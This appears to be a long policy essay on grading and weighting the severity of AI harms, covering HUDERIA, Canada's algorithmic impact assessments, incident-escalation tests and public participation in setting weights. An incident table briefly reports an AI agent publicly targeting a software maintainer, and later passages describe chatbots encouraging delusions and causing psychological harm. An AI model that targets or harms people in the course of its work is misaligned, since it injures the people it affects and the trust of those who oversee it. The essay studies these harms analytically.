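Human rights practitioners have their own way of grading severity. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, tell companies to judge an impact by its scale (how grave it is), its scope (how many people it affects) and whether it can be remedied. A company that can't address every impact at once should start with the most severe ones and those that would become impossible to remedy if it waited.

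The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), voluntary guidance from a human rights organisation of 46 countries, applies these criteria to AI. Assessors start with the system's purpose, design and setting, and list the rights and groups it could affect. They may then consult those groups. For each impact on each group, they judge scale, scope (including how long the effects last) and reversibility, and assess probability separately. Finally, they plan how to prevent or repair the harm.

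The table applies the three criteria to the harms that a regulator might have to rank.

| Harm | Scale | Scope | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed tumour | Possibly fatal | One patient per error | Good if a doctor catches it early, poor later |
| Wrongful job rejection | Lost income, perhaps an affront to dignity | Possibly every applicant from one group | Good while the post is open |
| Leaked medical record | From embarrassment to a lost job | Up to everyone in the database | Poor, since nobody can make readers forget |

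The missed tumour is worst on scale, while the leak may be worst on scope and reversibility. The criteria make a rater consider features that a count of deaths or dollars leaves out, but they don't rank the three harms.

The Council of Europe lets users decide how to combine the variables, whether by formula, matrix or rule. The Alan Turing Institute's original proposal included a formula. As Mantelero describes it, severity could contribute up to 6 points and likelihood up to 4, with no adequate reason for that ratio. The proposal also sorted the number of people affected into fixed bands, the lowest running from 1 to 10,000. If a health system discriminated against all 5,000 people in a country who had a rare disease, the harm would fall in that lowest band. Mantelero would instead measure the share of the relevant group affected. Harming all 50 members of a tiny group would then count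 the same as harming all 5 million members of a large one, so a rater needs both the number and the share.

Dropping the formula removed some arbitrary numbers, but two teams can now follow HUDERIA correctly and still disagree about which harm is worse, as they can with NIST's framework.

### A separate score for each right

The EU's AI Act requires some organisations to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they use it. Mantelero proposes a model for these assessments that gives each right its own result. Assessors use one grid to rate likelihood, based on the probability of an adverse outcome and the share of the relevant group exposed to it. They use a second to rate severity, based on the gravity of the harm and the effort needed to overcome it, and a third to combine the two ratings. All the levels are words, from "low" to "very high", and Mantelero prefers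 four levels partly because raters then can't settle on a middle one.

Mantelero accepts that one could merge the results for different rights into a single index, but rejects this on legal grounds because each right deserves protection independently of the others. Good protection of personal data, for example, does not make a discriminatory credit-scoring system acceptable. When rights conflict, a balancing test follows the assessment, and a competing interest may then justify even a high impact on one right.

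The comparison between rights is therefore only postponed. The delay has some value, because whoever does the balancing first sees the damage to each right before it is offset against anything else. But assessors can end up comparing rights earlier than Mantelero intends, because the model lets them plot the levels on one chart and use it to choose where to intervene first. A team that sees "very high" for privacy and "medium" for health will presumably start with privacy, which makes sense only if the levels mean the same for both rights. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues had to make that assumption too.

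### Ten incidents and an escalation test

Scales with separate columns can miss harm that builds up slowly or is spread across several columns. Gomez and colleagues found this when they designed a procedure for deciding which AI incidents need an international response and tried it on ten cases. Assessors first ask whether AI was a cause, then whether existing rules exclude the case, and then whether it is dangerous enough to act on before any harm occurs, as when a model helps someone make a biological weapon. They go on to consider links to other incidents, severity, spread across borders, irreversibility and near misses. The possible outcomes are escalate, alert and discard.

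| Incident | Outcome |
|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers using an AI coding tool | Escalate |
| Mass non-consensual sexual deepfakes | Escalate |
| Exposed database on a platform for AI agents | Alert |
| Psychological harm from chatbots | Escalate |
| AI agent publicly targeting a software maintainer | Alert |
| Alleged ricin plot, AI role unconfirmed | Discard |
| Reported use of AI to select military targets | Discard |
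| Alleged failure to report a user's violent chats before a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian influence campaigns using AI-written news | Escalate |
| Propaganda sites planted in AI training data | Escalate |

The deepfakes and the psychological harm were nearly missed under the scale Gomez and colleagues used. Users of the chatbot Grok made about 6,700 non-consensual sexual images an hour at the peak, but one image might rate only 2 or 3 for severity. OpenAI reported that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, but most single conversations would rate low. The level descriptions did not adequately cover distress, emotional dependence or loss of dignity, so both cases rated no higher than 3 in several columns, and there was no rule for adding across columns.

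Adding the columns would be worse. On the ten-column rubric of Saeri and colleagues, where every column scores at least 1, a disaster that killed over a million people and did no other harm would total 14, while a case with level 3 in three columns would total 16. A rule that several 3s make a 4 would avoid this, but it could count one injury more than once. A sexual deepfake, for example, might score as toxic content, a breach of privacy and a violation of rights.

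Gomez and colleagues' remedy is to cluster incidents that share a root cause within a set period and rate each cluster as a single case. Both cases escalated when rated this way. Clustering handles many instances of the same harm well, but it doesn't add different harms together. It is also unclear which level 4 description the clusters met, because neither case reached that level in any column, so the raters probably relied on their own judgement. The result also depends on the cluster's scope, which could be one company's chatbot for a month or every chatbot for a year.

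### Tolerances for harms that never stop

Psychological harm from chatbots has no clear beginning or end, so a test designed for separate incidents works badly. If continuing harm always triggers an alarm, officials will learn to ignore the alarm, and if it never does, they will miss a serious problem. Gomez and colleagues propose borrowing from finance, where firms compare fraud losses with a baseline and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. For AI, the trigger would be an abnormal change in a harm's rate, severity or distribution.

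This requires companies to measure the same thing, but OpenAI counts users with certain risk factors, while Anthropic counts conversations with "disempowerment potential", and the two categories only partly overlap. Anthropic's results show why trends are useful. Severe cases made up fewer than 1 in 1,000 interactions but became more common between late 2024 and late 2025.

A baseline can also make existing harm look normal. The 500,000 OpenAI users who show these signs each week are about 0.07 per cent of its weekly total. If the total doubled and the rate stayed the same, a million people a week would show them, and an alarm based on the rate would not go off. The Bank of England avoids part of this problem by making firms define the point at which disruption becomes intolerable. A ceiling on the number of people affected could do the same for chatbots, although somebody would have to justify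 the ceiling chosen.

These figures don't show how much harm the chatbots cause, because some users would have had the same symptoms anyway. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell from a single conversation whether a user's symptoms would have occurred without the chatbot. Comparing groups of users over time might help. A severity rating should cover only the harm that the chatbots add.

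### Many small harms against a few grave ones

Clustering assumes that small harms add up to large ones. T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) contains a well-known objection. A worker trapped in a television station is suffering painful electric shocks, and rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for millions of viewers. Most people would rescue him no matter how large the audience was, because no single viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as his.

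Alastair Norcross, however, argues in *Comparing Harms* (1997) that people already accept some deaths for the sake of many small conveniences. Lower speed limits would save lives, yet most drivers oppose them. But each driver faces only a small risk and benefits from faster roads, whereas the trapped worker is certain to suffer and gains nothing. This suggests that adding up harms and benefits across people is more acceptable when the same people share the risks and the benefits. That may describe chatbot users, but not the people shown in deepfakes.

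Tiny weights are also unreliable, because nobody can tell by reflection whether an upsetting message from a chatbot is a millionth or a ten-millionth as bad as a death. If 10 million people each receive one, the total harm equals ten deaths at the first weight and one death at the second.

Alex Voorhoeve's compromise in *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014) is to count smaller claims only if they are strong enough relative to the gravest one at stake. Lost jobs might then count against a serious injury, while brief annoyance would not. This requires an awkward cut-off, and whether a mild harm counts at all would depend on which other harms are on the list.

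Some harms look small only because raters consider them one at a time. Fifty wrongful rejections of 50 different applicants are a nuisance for each, but 50 rejections of one applicant by employers who use the same software could end a career. The Council of Europe therefore tells assessors to consider a system alongside others that serve similar purposes. It also suggests that any method of combining the variables account for both grave effects on a few people and mild effects on many, though it doesn't specify how many mild effects equal a grave one.

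### Children and other vulnerable people

The same event can do more damage to some people than to others. A chatbot that encourages a delusion is more dangerous to a user with psychosis, and the law treats sexual deepfakes of children differently from those of adults. Gomez and colleagues therefore recommend adjusting severity ratings for the vulnerability of the person harmed. They note that developers already predict users' ages and look for signs of mental illness, but that they do not use these classifications when rating incidents.

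A rater could make such an adjustment for either of two reasons. The first is accuracy. If a child suffers more from a deepfake, a correct description of the harm already justifies a higher rating. The second is what Derek Parfit called the priority view, which holds that preventing a harm of a given size matters more when the victim is worse off. Only the second reason justifies an extra weight, so a rater who describes the child's greater suffering and then applies a multiplier for childhood may be counting that suffering twice. Mantelero finds a similar fault in an earlier version of Canada's questionnaire, which added 3 points for particularly vulnerable clients and 4 for barriers to people with disabilities, although disability is itself a vulnerability.

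Opponents of extra weight also argue that all lives have equal worth, and that doubling the weight of a child's death implies an adult's life counts for half as much. To apply the weight, a company would also have to find out who is a child or mentally ill, which creates a privacy risk.

The adjustment can also be too large. Under Saeri and colleagues' rubric, moving a privacy breach from level 2 to level 3 because its victims are children could rate a breach affecting 1,000 children the same as one affecting a million adults. A modest multiplier on the number of victims would be easier to defend.

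### Harms to animals and AI systems

None of that rubric's ten columns covers harm to animals for their own sake. The environmental column includes endangered species and collapsing ecosystems, but a farm-management program that made a billion chickens more miserable without threatening any species could score "negligible". Saeri and colleagues acknowledge they probably undercounted risks to animals. HUDERIA has the same limit by design, since it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

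The survey included the welfare and rights of AI systems among its 24 risks, and 48 experts reported relevant expertise. Saeri and colleagues told them to rate this risk using the column for human and civil rights, adapting it where appropriate. The experts found this difficult, and some rated harm to people who wrongly believe AI systems have feelings. The researchers left the results out of their main figures and warned readers not to take the low ratings as a judgement that the risk is unimportant.

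One expert put the chance of AI systems capable of suffering at about one in a million, but thought the suffering could exceed that of all factory farming by many orders of magnitude. On a scale that stops at 5, that chance raises the mean severity by only 0.000004. If the harm instead counted a billion times as much as a negligible one, a one-in-a-million chance of it would count 1,000 times as much as a negligible harm that was certain. The cap keeps an extreme guess from dominating the ranking, but using it means assuming that nothing can be much worse than a million human deaths. Where researchers have no suitable way to measure a harm, marking it "not assessed" is more accurate than giving it a low score.

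### Separate columns, limits and strict priority

Several compromises allow some comparisons between harms without adding everything up. The mildest is to report each kind of harm in its own column, as Mantelero does for rights and some critics of drug rankings do for drugs. A financial gain then can't hide a violation of rights. The drawback, as with the drug tables, is that someone usually has to supply weights in the end and may not disclose them.

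Dodgson and colleagues suggest a firmer approach to unacceptable results, ruling out options that cross a limit before weighing the rest. The EU does something similar when it bans some uses of AI outright instead of putting them on its high-risk list. Under HUDERIA, assessors can reject a system as incompatible with human rights, although at the same stage they also consider whether its benefits outweigh its risks.

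Limits work less well when violations are uncertain, as Frank Jackson and Michael Smith argue in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). Every hiring program has some chance of discriminating illegally, so a rule against any chance would ban them all. If a regulator instead permits a chance of up to 1 per cent, ten programs with a 0.9 per cent chance each would all pass, but the chance of at least one violation would be nearly 9 per cent if the risks are independent. A limit also rules out a system just over it while leaving one just inside it to ordinary weighing. A Dutch government model makes this change more gradual by requiring a justification for serious interference with a right, and only due diligence for moderate interference. Mantelero objects that the model puts fundamental rights on the same level as other public values, which brings back the trade-offs that a limit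 should exclude.

A regulator who gives deaths strict priority compares options by deaths alone and considers other harms only to break ties. John Rawls gave basic liberties this kind of priority over economic gains in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). But estimated deaths are almost never equal, so the other harms would hardly ever matter. The regulator would have to accept a million leaked medical records to reduce expected deaths by 0.001. The UN Guiding Principles avoid this result by using severity only to decide which impacts a company addresses first; the company is still expected to address the rest. That works when the lesser harms can wait, but a regulator who runs out of money before reaching them has given them a weight of zero.

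## Can severity weights be made open to challenge?

A regulator that decides how many leaked records count as much as a death has made a choice that the people affected may reject. Publishing the weights lets them see that choice, but to challenge it they also need the regulator's reasons and a procedure through which an objection can change the weights. A regulator can publish and explain its weights without providing such a procedure.

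### A published score that applicants cannot dispute

Canada's immigration department uses software to sort visitor visa applications from abroad by complexity. The software automatically finds some applicants eligible, while officers make every refusal. The department's published impact assessment rated the system Level II, or "moderate impact". *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared the assessment with what visa applicants wrote on Reddit.

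The department rated the system's effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", explaining that the system only sorts applications, automates only favourable findings, and follows existing law. The assessment explains little else. Only nine of the 65 risk questions ask for a long answer, and the assessment repeatedly notes that supporting documents are not public. It also doesn't explain why each answer is worth the points it gets.

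Applicants on Reddit described harms that the rating doesn't seem to account for, especially delay and uncertainty. One was pregnant and wanted her parents with her when the baby came in November. Their first application had failed, and she feared that another refusal would hurt their chances later. Posts like this are a reason to ask whether the department considered how waiting affects families, though they don't show that the software caused a delay or a refusal, and people with bad experiences are probably more likely to post. An applicant can contest a refusal, but Das and colleagues describe no procedure for contesting the "little to no impact" rating.

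*A relationship and not a thing* (2022) treats accountability as a relationship between developers and a body with power over them. That body would require consultation with the people affected, make developers reduce the harms they can, and publish parts of the assessments. By that standard, Canada's departments do not answer to anyone for the severity ratings in the self-assessments they publish.

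### What a critic needs to see

Someone who wants to dispute a weighting needs the anchors that define each severity level, because without them "moderate" could mean anything. Individual ratings show whether an average hides disagreement, and the composition of the panel shows whose views are missing. The aggregation rule and any sensitivity analysis show whether an objection would change the ranking. Records of dissent also help, because a panel member may already have made the critic's argument. The table shows how two AI weightings compare with this list.

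| What a critic needs | Survey of 272 experts | Canada's impact assessments |
|---|---|---|
| Anchors | Published, many with numbers | Mostly labels, such as "moderate impact" |
| Individual ratings | Data deposited online | One set of answers per system, with points |
| Who did the rating | Breakdown by region, gender and expertise | The department responsible for the system |
| Aggregation rule | Published | Published |
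| Effect of other weights | Not reported | Not reported |
| Dissents | Anonymous comments | No separate record |
| A way to get the weights changed | None, but anyone can reanalyse the data | Reviews run by officials |

The expert survey is more open to challenge, largely because Saeri and colleagues deposited their data. A critic who thinks a catastrophe deserves more than five times the weight of negligible harm can recalculate the ranking without permission. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat offers the questionnaire for reuse under an open licence, so critics could also change its points and rescore every published assessment, but their version would have no official effect.

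Canada's assessments are weaker on who made the judgements and why. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* for an AI assistant that would help clear a backlog of pay cases lists a unit, "Human Capital Management – Data Modernization", as the respondent rather than a person. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) examined the assessment of a tool that reads employee reviews and found little discussion of why the tool might do harm. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2025 revision should help, because it includes questions about which teams departments consulted and why they chose each severity rating.

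Governments can also disclose a great deal about their AI systems but nothing about severity. In November 2025 Canada published a register of 409 AI systems in 42 federal organisations. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, list its fields, which include each system's users, developer, data sources and expected results, but no severity rating. They conclude that such registers risk offering "visibility without contestability". The employment insurance model discussed earlier has an entry, which describes how the model finds claims that a recalculation would not change. A claimant could learn the model's purpose from the entry, but not that the department had rated the economic impact of its mistakes as "little to no".

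### Challenges to Canada's assessments

Departments were slow to publish assessments. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cites a newspaper report that only one, the Treasury Board's own, had appeared early in the policy. Western News (2024) counted 18 by April 2024, five years after the requirement took effect, and Kaye counted 22 that August, nearly half of them about immigration systems.

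The government has revised the questionnaire several times, but officials led the revisions. The Logic's *Federal rules on AI too narrow and risk ‘damaging public trust’* describes an unpublished internal review that criticised the scope of the rules. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's consultation paper, *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, then raised issues such as peer review and when departments should release their assessments. There seems to be no public record of an affected person getting a severity rating or point value changed.

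Lawyers have found other uses for the documents. Kaye interviewed William Tao, an immigration lawyer in British Columbia who had tried with little success to obtain the department's analyses of how its systems affect different groups. The department then published one with its assessment of a triage tool for a youth work programme. Tao and others learned from it that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affect how the tool categorises applicants. That information could help a lawyer question a client's treatment, but it gives the client no say in how severe the government considers a mistake.

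Courts have helped little, because they usually review a decision about one person. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), an applicant objected to the immigration department's use of Chinook, a separate tool that summarises visa files. The Federal Court found that an officer had made the decision and asked whether it was reasonable. A judge can answer that question without examining how anyone rated the software's impact.

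Peer review comes closer to opening the weights to challenge. In its guidance, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (2025) tells reviewers to examine both the assessment and the documents behind it. But in practice, the National Research Council's review of the visa system mainly covered the modelling. The Council suggested trying more complex models, and the department declined because simple decision trees are easier to explain. Their exchange of reasons was about accuracy and clarity, not about how bad it is to wrongly delay a visa.

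An auditor with access to internal files can go further. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the province had approved 20 vendors of "AI scribes", which write medical notes from doctors' conversations with patients. Evaluators had noticed errors, including invented information, in notes from most of the approved vendors' systems. The province approved five vendors that had not submitted the required threat and privacy assessments. Supply Ontario, the purchasing agency, accepted four of the auditor's five recommendations to it and part of the other. The audit was about purchasing, but the same powers would let an auditor ask how much weight evaluators gave to an inaccurate note and why.

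Weak follow-through is also common outside Canada. The Scottish Government's literature review *Impact assessment in governments* found that officials often carry out only minimal impact assessments and tend to start them late, when an objection is less likely to change the policy.

### What happens when the public is asked

The closest thing to a public weighting of AI harms may be a 2019 experiment with two British citizens' juries, described in *Trading Off Accuracy and Explainability in AI Decision-Making* (Van der Veer et al., 2021). Each jury had 18 members, who met for five days and heard from experts. They chose between AI systems that were more accurate and systems that could better explain their decisions, in two medical settings and two non-medical ones, including recruitment. The jurors preferred accuracy in the medical settings. In the others, they valued explanations at least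 as much as accuracy, partly because a rejected applicant can learn from an explanation.

The juries show that lay people can make trade-offs that depend on the setting, which a single weight for "transparency" would not capture. The UK's data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute drew on the results for their 2020 guidance on explaining AI decisions. But 36 people are a small sample, and the guidance did not require anyone to follow the jurors' preferences.

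Timing can limit a panel's influence too. In early 2024 Belgium convened 60 residents for three weekends to discuss AI in Europe. EU negotiators had agreed on the text of the AI Act in December 2023, so the panel could influence later policy but not the Act's list of high-risk uses.

AI companies have tested public input more directly. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues asked about 1,000 Americans what principles a chatbot should follow. Participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. About half of the resulting principles overlapped with those Anthropic had written. The researchers trained one model on each set. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias on a standard test and did about as well in language and mathematics.

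Public input therefore had a modest effect on model behaviour, mainly in a research model. Anthropic later added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its Claude 3 models. OpenAI ran a similar exercise in 2025, asking more than 1,000 people in various countries to rank chatbot replies, and then revised some of its published rules for model behaviour. In both cases the company chose which public views to adopt, so participants could influence the rules but not require a change. Neither company asked people how many harms of one kind are as bad as one harm of another kind.

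Local assessments raise the same question of power. Young and Kneese (2025), in *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, describe a community-based assessment of a computer vision pilot run by the city of San José, during which a front-page newspaper article made the pilot public. In their view, how an organisation responds to an assessment's evidence matters most. A city has less reason to listen if it has already bought the cameras.

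### More objective scoring

One response to disputed weights is to rely less on judgement. Murphy and Matthews (2026), in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, argue that people who rate AI risks by intuition tend to underestimate them, especially when a high rating would delay a product. They propose 64 factors that an assessor can document, such as the number of users, the sensitivity of the data and whether anyone has tested for bias. As a rule of thumb, the severity rating starts at 1, and each relevant factor raises it by one level, up to 5. Data exposure would be rated at least 4 if the system has many users and the data is very sensitive and valuable.

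This would make assessments easier to challenge on the facts. An outsider can check whether a bias test took place, but not a manager's feeling that a risk is "moderate". Two assessors would probably also agree more often, although Murphy and Matthews acknowledge that their method still needs testing in real organisations.

Adding one level per factor still applies weights, because it makes a large number of users count exactly as much as very sensitive data. Suppose a tool that looks for tumours has few users, and the only relevant factor is how critical its output is. It would rate 2 for severity, below the data leak, although a missed tumour can kill. Murphy and Matthews let assessors adjust such results, which reintroduces judgement.

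Their formula for overall risk, likelihood × severity × (1 − control effectiveness ÷ 5), also depends on a judgement about how much controls reduce risk. Each input is rated from 1 to 5, so even the most likely and most severe harm scores 0 if its controls are rated 5. A company that trusts its own controls could therefore give a possible catastrophe the lowest score.

Murphy and Matthews present their method partly as a response to a US executive order that requires AI models bought by the government to be free from ideological bias. The order concerns what models produce and does not imply that a company can find an objectively correct severity weight for a leaked record. Murphy and Matthews themselves write that eliminating subjective judgement is "neither possible nor desirable".

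### Weights as political choices

The opposite ideal comes from environmental regulation. In 1983 the US National Research Council advised agencies to keep the scientific assessment of a risk distinct from decisions about what to do. Its 1996 report *Understanding Risk* argued that values enter much earlier, when somebody decides which harms to study and how to measure them. For example, a study of a polluted river that counts only cancers leaves out the loss of livelihood that worries people who fish there. The report recommended alternating between analysis and deliberation, with the people affected taking part from the start.

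Philosophers make a related argument about science itself, called the argument from inductive risk. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist must decide how much evidence is enough, and that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose missing a dangerous AI model is nine times as bad as raising a false alarm. An evaluator should then raise the alarm whenever the probability of danger is above 10 per cent, because at 10 per cent the expected harms of the two mistakes are equal (0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1). If a miss is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 per cent.

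Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can report the probability of a hypothesis, rather than accept or reject it, and let someone else choose the threshold. This is good advice for AI forecasts. Saeri and colleagues, for example, highlight risks with more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, but they also publish the estimates, so readers can choose a different threshold.

Jeffrey's reply works less well for judgements made before anyone calculates a probability. Heather Douglas gives an example in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers on three occasions to see whether dioxin causes cancer, and their tumour counts differed. Counting borderline cases as tumours risks needless regulation, while leaving them out risks missing a carcinogen. The unanimity rule in Wu and colleagues' medical benchmark involves a similar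 choice, since it avoids false alarms but misses some dangerous errors. Researchers have to choose a rule, but they can publish results under more than one.

### Gaming, capture and expertise

Developers who know the weights can aim for a low score without reducing harm. This happens with public targets generally. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood, 2006) describes how English ambulance services had to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening calls within eight minutes. Some services' records then showed a suspicious number of response times just under eight minutes.

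Keeping the weights secret would make this harder, but it would also stop honest developers from learning what to fix, and well-connected companies might find out the weights anyway. Publishing the weights and checking the answers is better. An auditor can compare departments' claims with their files for a random sample of systems, with extra checks on those just below a cut-off. The Ontario audit found missing documents this way.

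Public participation is slow and expensive. Giving each of the 409 systems in Canada's register its own five-day jury of 18 people would take 36,810 days of jurors' time. A jury could instead set weights for common harms, such as a month's delay or a leaked medical file, and departments would apply them until the next review. Pilots of the Dutch government's human rights assessment for algorithms led to a related recommendation that municipalities using the same algorithm coordinate better (Government of the Netherlands, 2024).

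Organised groups can also dominate a process that is open to anyone. Selecting members at random makes this harder but can leave out small groups. If 1 per cent of the population has a certain disability, there is about a 70 per cent chance that none of 36 people chosen at random will have it. Organisers can reserve places for people likely to suffer the harm, though somebody then has to justify who gets them.

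Experts also know more about consequences, and a jury that misjudges them will produce a bad ranking even if its procedure is fair. But this is a reason to have experts estimate the consequences, not to have them set the weights.

### Experts for effects, representatives for weights

In an invented example, the immigration department's experts estimate that its software gives 50,000 people a visa decision one month sooner and makes 10,000 people with complex cases wait two months longer. If every month counts the same, the software does more good than harm, because it saves 50,000 months of waiting and adds 20,000. But it does more harm than good if a month's delay in a complex case is more than 2.5 times as bad as a month's delay in a simple one. An applicants' group could dispute the estimate of 10,000 people before an auditor, or argue before a representative panel that long waits separate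 families and deserve a weight of 3. Either challenge could change the result, and each would go to people suited to judge it.

Oregon tried something close to this around 1990, when it ranked medical treatments to decide which ones its public insurance for poor people would cover. Doctors estimated what each treatment achieved, about 1,000 residents rated health problems in a telephone survey, and a state commission combined these estimates and ratings with costs. The first list put a type of dental cap just ahead of surgery for ectopic pregnancy, which can be fatal. The commissioners dropped the formula and reordered the list, partly in light of values residents had expressed at 47 public meetings. Health workers were heavily over-represented at those meetings, and few of the poor people whose treatment was at stake attended.

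In 1992 the federal government refused to approve Oregon's plan. It objected that the survey ratings could reflect a belief that life with a disability is worth less, so using them might break discrimination law. Oregon removed the ratings and won approval in 1993. This is a rare successful challenge to published severity weights, and those weights had come from the public. A majority can undervalue harm to a minority just as a panel of experts can, so weights set by a representative body still need to be open to legal challenge.

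In Britain, by contrast, citizens supported the principle of taking severity into account, but officials chose the weights. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund, set up a Citizens Council of 30 members in 2002 to advise it on questions of value. In 2008 most of the council's members said that NICE should consider the severity of an illness. Since 2022 NICE has multiplied the health gains from some treatments for severe conditions by 1.2 or 1.7. It set those numbers to keep the total extra weight roughly the same as under an older rule for treatments at the end of life. NICE consulted the public on its new methods, and companies and patient groups can appeal against its recommendations, but mainly on grounds such as unfairness or unreasonableness.

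No regulator seems to have tried the full arrangement for AI. Canada could try it without new technology, because its questionnaire already separates the answers from the points. Departments would keep answering the questions, auditors would check a sample of the answers, and a paid panel that included people subject to these systems would set the points every few years. Applicants would also need the right to request a review of a severity rating and get a written reply by a deadline.
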